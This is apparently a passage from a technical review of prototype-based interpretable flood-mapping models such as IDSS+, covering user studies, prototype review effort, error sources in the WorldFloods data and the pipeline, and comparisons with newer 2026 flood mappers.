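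- In *ProDG* (2026), the prototypes were artificially generated images. Participants could tell explanations based on the model's strongest classes from explanations based on random classes more often than chance on ImageNet, so a prototype doesn't have to be real to be informative.
- *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two groups of 25 people who watched a simulated racing car. Prototypes of the driving program's decisions helped one group to anticipate its failures, compared with a group that had no explanations.

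The racing study is the most encouraging because it measured the benefit against a group without prototypes. A similar study for flood maps could give analysts a mix of correctly and incorrectly classified pixels. One group would see only the label, another the averaged bands, and a third the real prototypes with their surroundings. Comparing the share of errors each group found would show whether real pixels help people.

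### The work of reviewing every prototype

An auditor has to open at most ten prototypes for a single pixel, but reviewing the whole set before an emergency takes much longer. The table compares the time needed to check one real pixel per prototype with the time needed to check ten members of its cluster, assuming two minutes per source image.

| System | Prototypes | One pixel each (hours) | Ten members each (hours) |
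|---|---|---|---|
| IDSS+, 20 per class | 60 | 2 | 20 |
| IDSS+, 100 per class | 300 | 10 | 100 |
| IDSS, 500 per class | 1,500 | 50 | 500 |

One person could review 300 real pixels in a few days. The 1,500 rules in IDSS contain 19,500 average band values, and a person could read them all without seeing any source image. Davoodi and colleagues similarly say that ProtoPNet's users can't be expected to look at all 2,000 of its bird prototypes.

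Reviewers may also disagree about what they find. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) trained a ProtoPNet on bird photographs with added coloured squares, then asked 31 people to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. On average, participants removed 80.8 prototypes (standard deviation 44.6) in 33.6 minutes. Coloured squares are much easier to recognise than a flooded field that has drained, so reviewers of flood prototypes might differ even more.

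A reviewer can save time by starting with the prototypes that matter most. Gautam and colleagues found that most earlier models of this kind tend to have prototypes that never affect a prediction. Counting how often each prototype affects a prediction on a set of recent images would identify any that the reviewer could leave until last. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) instead picks out prototypes whose examples seem to show different things, and lets users split them in two. A flood analyst could use the same method to split a cluster that mixes drained fields with water.

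Deleting a prototype from IDSS+ requires no retraining, but a prototype that looks wrong may still matter for accuracy. In a skin-cancer classifier with 21 prototypes, Donnelly and colleagues judged ten to be irrelevant or redundant. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%, but removing the tenth as well lowered it to 57.9%. A flood team should therefore recheck accuracy on the validation maps after each round of deletions.

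## Where the method makes mistakes on new images

Correcting or deleting prototypes removes only one source of error. A mistake on a new image can also come from the U-Net's latent vectors or from the labels used to train the U-Net. When IDSS+ runs inside a larger system, the mistake may come from an earlier stage.

### Four floods in series of images

IDSS+ is the third stage of IMAFD, the system that searches series of images for floods. The first stage picks out unusual images, and the second marks the pixels that have changed. IDSS+ labels the changed pixels as land, water or cloud, and the last stage uses the change in water area to decide whether there is a flood.

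Zhang and colleagues tested the labelling on four flood series from RaVAEn, a collection of satellite images of natural disasters. Each series has 14 Sentinel-2 images from before a flood and one from after it, on which experts marked the flooded pixels by hand. The team ran the test once with IDSS+ and once with the ordinary U-Net. Precision in the table is TP / (TP + FP), the share of pixels labelled as flood that are flood.

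| Series | IDSS+ precision (%) | IDSS+ recall (%) | IDSS+ water IoU (%) | U-Net precision (%) | U-Net recall (%) | U-Net water IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.64 | 79.22 | 68.59 | 81.93 | 79.39 | 67.56 |
| 2 | 60.87 | 89.51 | 56.82 | 57.79 | 90.71 | 54.56 |
| 3 | 43.51 | 91.13 | 41.74 | 41.90 | 91.66 | 40.35 |
| 4 | 65.63 | 80.24 | 56.50 | 64.16 | 86.75 | 58.44 |
| Mean | 63.41 | 85.03 | 55.91 | 61.45 | 87.13 | 55.23 |

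IDSS+ had higher precision than the U-Net in every series, but lower recall. Its mean IoU was 0.68 points higher, but that average covers only four floods, and the U-Net had the higher IoU on the fourth.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the U-Net tends to overpredict floods, but by the same figures IDSS+ misses more of them. For every 100 flooded pixels in series 4, IDSS+ missed about 20 and raised 42 false alarms, while the U-Net missed 13 and raised 48. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues consider a missed flood worse than a false alarm, and by that standard the U-Net did better on all four series. The U-Net also recognises cloud better on WorldFloods.

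The paper doesn't specify whether IDSS+ used k-means or k-medoids here, so the RaVAEn results can't show which kind of prototype makes fewer mistakes on new floods.

### Which stage made the mistake

The second stage compares each pixel with its own history. It computes a similarity

s = 1 / (1 + ‖x − μ‖² + v)

and marks the pixel as changed if s is below a threshold. Here x is the pixel's value in the new image, μ is its mean over earlier normal images, and v is the variance of those earlier values. A large v lowers s even when the new value equals the mean. If v is 1, for instance, s can never exceed 0.5. A river that changes colour through the year could therefore count as changed when nothing unusual has happened. If IDSS+ then correctly labelled it as water, the system would report a flood that didn't exist, and the prototypes would not be to blame.

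The U-Net and IDSS+ runs used the same change maps, so some of the flood pixels that IDSS+ missed can be traced to labelling. In series 4, the U-Net found 86.75% of the flood, so the change detector must have marked at least that much. IDSS+ found 80.24%, so at least 6.5 of the 19.8 pixels it missed per 100 flood pixels were labelling errors. The other 13.3 could have come from either change detection or labelling. By the same reasoning, labelling errors account for at least 0.2 of the 20.8 pixels missed per 100 in series 1, 1.2 of 10.5 in series 2 and 0.5 of 8.9 in series 3.

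False alarms are harder to attribute to one component, since each occurs only when the change detector marks a pixel and the labeller calls it water. In series 3, IDSS+ raised 118 false alarms for every 100 flooded pixels and the U-Net raised 127. Changing the labeller made little difference, which suggests a shared cause, either the change detector or the latent vectors that both labellers use. Zhang and colleagues do not score the change detector separately. Publishing its recall, and scoring IDSS+ on every pixel of the images taken after the floods, would narrow down the cause.

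The first stage makes mistakes of its own. Using the 13 band values, it found all four floods, but its precision ranged from 0.11 to 0.50. Each series has one flood image, so it flagged nine, two, three and six images in the four series. With latent features from a pretrained vision transformer, it missed one of the four floods.

### What the feature extractor has merged

If the U-Net gives a pixel of muddy water and a pixel of wet soil the same latent vector, each prototype is the same distance from both. The two pixels therefore have the same ten nearest prototypes and get the same label, which must be wrong for one of them. If 60 of every 100 pixels with that vector are water and 40 are soil, any method that uses only the vector will mislabel at least 40. This limit applies to both centroids and real pixels, however many the system stores.

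IDSS+ can correct some of the U-Net's mistakes and add others, because the neighbour vote can use differences between latent vectors that the U-Net's last layer ignores. This fits the mixed results on RaVAEn.

Networks that learn from another network's output inherit errors in a similar way. In *Distilling a Geospatial Foundation Model into Compact Surface-Water Segmenters*, Schmalstieg, Müller and Samek (2026) used the labels and probabilities from Prithvi-EO-2.0, a foundation model with 300 million weights, to train much smaller "student" networks. The students shared the large model's errors on shadow, snow and small floods. Schmalstieg and colleagues conclude that further gains must come from the large model and the training data, not from larger students. Prototypes depend even more directly on their feature extractor, because its features are their only information about the image.

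### Shadow, mud, thin cloud and mixed pixels

Zhang and colleagues do not break down the errors of IDSS+ by type of ground, but tests of other flood mappers on Sentinel-2 images show which pixels it is likely to misclassify.

Shadow, like water, is dark in the infrared. Schmalstieg and colleagues collected 49 dry image tiles and counted a false alarm whenever a model labelled more than 1% of a tile as water. On the 28 ordinary tiles, each trained network raised about one false alarm. On the 21 tiles with shadow or snow, the large model raised 10 and its main student raised 12. A modified water index (MNDWI), which replaces the near-infrared band in NDWI with a short-wave infrared band, raised 16. Learning from labelled images therefore helped much less on shadow and snow than on ordinary ground.

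Portalés-Julià and colleagues found that their networks also labelled ground as water where a flood had drained and left mud and debris. They attribute this to training images whose flood outlines came from another day. Such a map helps to assess damage but could mislead a rescue team that needs to know where the water is now.

The original WorldFloods U-Net must label each pixel as land, water or cloud, so it often labels thin cloud as cloud even when water is visible underneath. IDSS+ has the same three classes. Portalés-Julià and colleagues gave their network two separate outputs, one for cloud or clear sky and one for land or water. In scenes with many thin clouds, its IoU was significantly higher than the three-class network's, although both did worse there than in clear scenes. A prototype system could also produce two outputs by giving each prototype two labels and holding a separate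 vote for each.

Aybar, Bautista and colleagues report in *CloudSEN12+*, a large set of hand-labelled Sentinel-2 images, that even expert labellers had difficulty agreeing on thin cloud, faint cloud shadow and snow. Their second review covered 3,570 images and found errors in 452, though few were serious.

Mixed pixels contain both water and land, so neither label is fully correct, whichever prototypes the method uses. *Accuracy and efficiency of compact foundation models for surface-water mapping during floods* (Farajpoor and Narimani, 2026) reports that pixels within two pixels of the water's edge made up 7.1% of the test data but 68% to 76% of the networks' errors. A U-Net mislabelled 17.8% of these pixels and 0.63% of the others. Portalés-Julià and colleagues also found lower accuracy in towns and forests, where a 10-metre pixel often combines water with roofs or trees.

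### Errors in the WorldFloods labels

Some of these mistakes come from the training data. The first version of WorldFloods left out small streams that the Copernicus flood maps included, so a network trained on it could learn to classify narrow streams as land. A real stream pixel could also become a land prototype.

Portalés-Julià and colleagues corrected the dataset in 2023. They removed maps that were mostly cloud or had serious labelling errors, and corrected more than 200 others by hand. They also restored the small streams, added floods from 2019 to 2023 and chose new validation and test maps. The new version covers more floods but has fewer patches of 256 by 256 pixels, about 75,000 compared with about 180,000 in the original.

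The IDSS+ paper of 2024 still used the first version. Choosing new prototypes from the corrected maps would take little effort and would fix many of their labels, but the latent vectors would still come from a U-Net trained on the old labels. To fix both problems, the team would have to retrain the U-Net and then choose the prototypes again.

Chiriaco and colleagues show that hand-drawn outlines are not always more accurate than carefully checked automatic ones. They also note that the permanent-water map used with WorldFloods has 30-metre pixels and lacks most narrow rivers. Subtracting this map to isolate the floodwater will therefore count those rivers as flooded.

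### Coloured squares on birds

A feature extractor can also learn a clue that exists only in the training images, as the networks in the JPEG experiment did. Angelov and colleagues tested how this affects centroids and real examples. They used bird photographs from *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022), by Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, who had painted coloured squares on the training images of three of the five species. Every crested auklet, for example, had a blue square. The test images had no squares, so a model that relied on them would fail.

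Angelov and colleagues either left each network frozen or finetuned it on the painted images for 15 epochs. They then scored both kinds of prototype as they had on unpainted birds. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Feature extractor | Frozen: centroids (%) | Frozen: real images (%) | Finetuned: centroids (%) | Finetuned: real images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.52 | 64.13 | 73.19 | 71.00 |
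| ResNet-50 | 76.68 | 67.68 | 67.16 | 69.03 |
| ViT | 80.70 | 82.88 | 66.58 | 73.99 |

With frozen VGG-16, real images scored 14.4 points below centroids, almost twice the gap on unpainted birds. With frozen ViT, real images scored 2.2 points above centroids, but each score varied by about two points between runs, so the two kinds of prototype did about equally well. With the finetuned ViT, real images led by 7.4 points, but this lead is also uncertain because the scores varied by more than five points. These results give no general reason to prefer either kind of prototype when the training data contain a false clue.

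Finetuning had a clearer effect on centroids, lowering their scores by 5.3 to 14.1 points. Angelov and colleagues conclude in the 2025 revision of their paper that finetuned models are consistently worse when such clues are present. In their results, this is not true for real images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, where finetuning raised scores by 6.9 and 1.4 points.

In one example, relying on the painted squares led the finetuned ViT to label an unpainted black-footed albatross as a sooty albatross, a similar species whose training images had no squares. The frozen ViT labelled it correctly. Angelov and colleagues also found that finetuning on the painted images had moved the latent vectors of the training birds away from those of the unpainted test birds.

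The U-Net in IDSS+ resembles the finetuned networks because it learned from the same flood images that supply the prototypes. Its latent vectors may therefore already include any false clue in WorldFloods. Real prototypes could still help a person notice the problem, just as someone who opened the auklet prototypes would see a blue square on every bird.

### Distance as a partial warning

Angelov and colleagues observed that misclassified images tend to lie farther from their nearest prototype than correctly classified ones. They illustrate this with six photographs, all compared in the latent space of the same frozen ViT:

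| Dataset | Distance, correct label | Distance, wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 26.1 | 34.2 |
| STL-10 | 27.8 | 37.0 |
| Caltech-101 | 22.5 | 35.7 |

A distance threshold of 30 would separate all six, but six chosen examples can't show how often the warning would work. In the albatross example, the frozen ViT's nearest prototype was at 39.12 and belonged to the right species. The second nearest, at 39.14, was a sooty albatross, and the farthest prototype shown was at 39.93. Distances this similar give the user little information.

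Because the vote count in IDSS+ doesn't reflect distance, all ten prototypes may vote for the same class even when a pixel is unlike anything in the training data. IDSS+ already calculates the distances, so it could warn the user when a pixel is far from its prototypes, with almost no extra computation. The team could set the distance threshold on the validation maps, for instance so that it flags 5% of the correctly labelled pixels, and then count how many mislabelled pixels it flags. Centroids and real pixels would need separate thresholds, because new pixels typically lie at different distances from centroids than from real pixels.

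This warning would work best for unfamiliar pixels. It would fail when the U-Net gave two kinds of ground the same latent vector. For example, muddy water with the latent vector of wet soil would lie very close to land prototypes.

In ordinary networks, entropy can serve as a comparable warning. It is 0 when a network gives one class all the probability for a pixel and highest when it gives water and land equal probability. Farajpoor and Narimani found that high entropy identified many but not all of the misclassified pixels.

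### How flood mappers perform in 2026

The 2024 scores of IDSS+ are now out of date, because newer models have been tested on larger and more varied data. Schmalstieg and colleagues compared several of these newer models on the second version of WorldFloods and on STURM-Flood, another set of Sentinel-2 flood maps. None of the models had trained on either dataset. The first three columns of scores give water IoU, averaged over floods. The last gives the share of 200 water-free image windows in which the model labelled more than 1% of the pixels as water, averaged over nine floods.

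| Model | Weights | WorldFloods test, 11 floods (%) | WorldFloods, 97 other floods (%) | STURM-Flood, 29 floods (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi-EO-2.0 | 300 million | 79.4 | 60.7 | 49.9 | 1.5 |
| U-Net with ResNet-50 | 32.5 million | 79.3 | 61.4 | 48.5 | 2.2 |
| EfficientViT-B0 | 0.7 million | 79.7 | 60.8 | 50.1 | 5.4 |
| Tiny student | 12,230 | 79.2 | 60.0 | 48.1 | 7.1 |
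| MNDWI, threshold 0 | None | 71.2 | 49.3 | 50.4 | 57.0 |

The IDSS+ score of 74.52% doesn't belong in this table because it comes from other test maps and doesn't give each flood equal weight. The drop from about 79% on the official test floods to about 61% on the 97 others matters more. Some of this drop may be due to poorer labels, because the 97 floods come from the training and validation maps. The low scores on STURM-Flood are partly due to its many small floods, where a slight error at the water's edge greatly reduces IoU. Even so, a score from a few carefully chosen maps probably overstates how well a model will do on a new flood.

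Accuracy also varies greatly between floods. Farajpoor and Narimani trained a U-Net with 7.8 million weights on Sen1Floods11, a set of hand-labelled images from 11 floods. The U-Net reached an IoU of 85.6% on new images of floods it had trained on. When they left each flood out of training in turn, its mean IoU on the left-out floods was 77.7%, with 52.2% in Paraguay and 86.4% in Sri Lanka. A pretrained Prithvi model of the same size scored 83.3% and 76.8% in the same tests. A U-Net is therefore a reasonable feature extractor for a prototype system, although the one in IDSS+ learned from outdated labels.

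The proposal to compare band values directly, so that the printed rule makes the decision, might work poorly on unfamiliar floods, even if it looked accurate on familiar ones. In the newer tests, Schmalstieg and colleagues trained a small network on single pixels and another on windows of five by five pixels. The two performed similarly on Sen1Floods11, but on STURM-Flood the network with the window scored 16.3 points higher. Prototypes that use only a pixel's own band values might have the same weakness as the single-pixel network.
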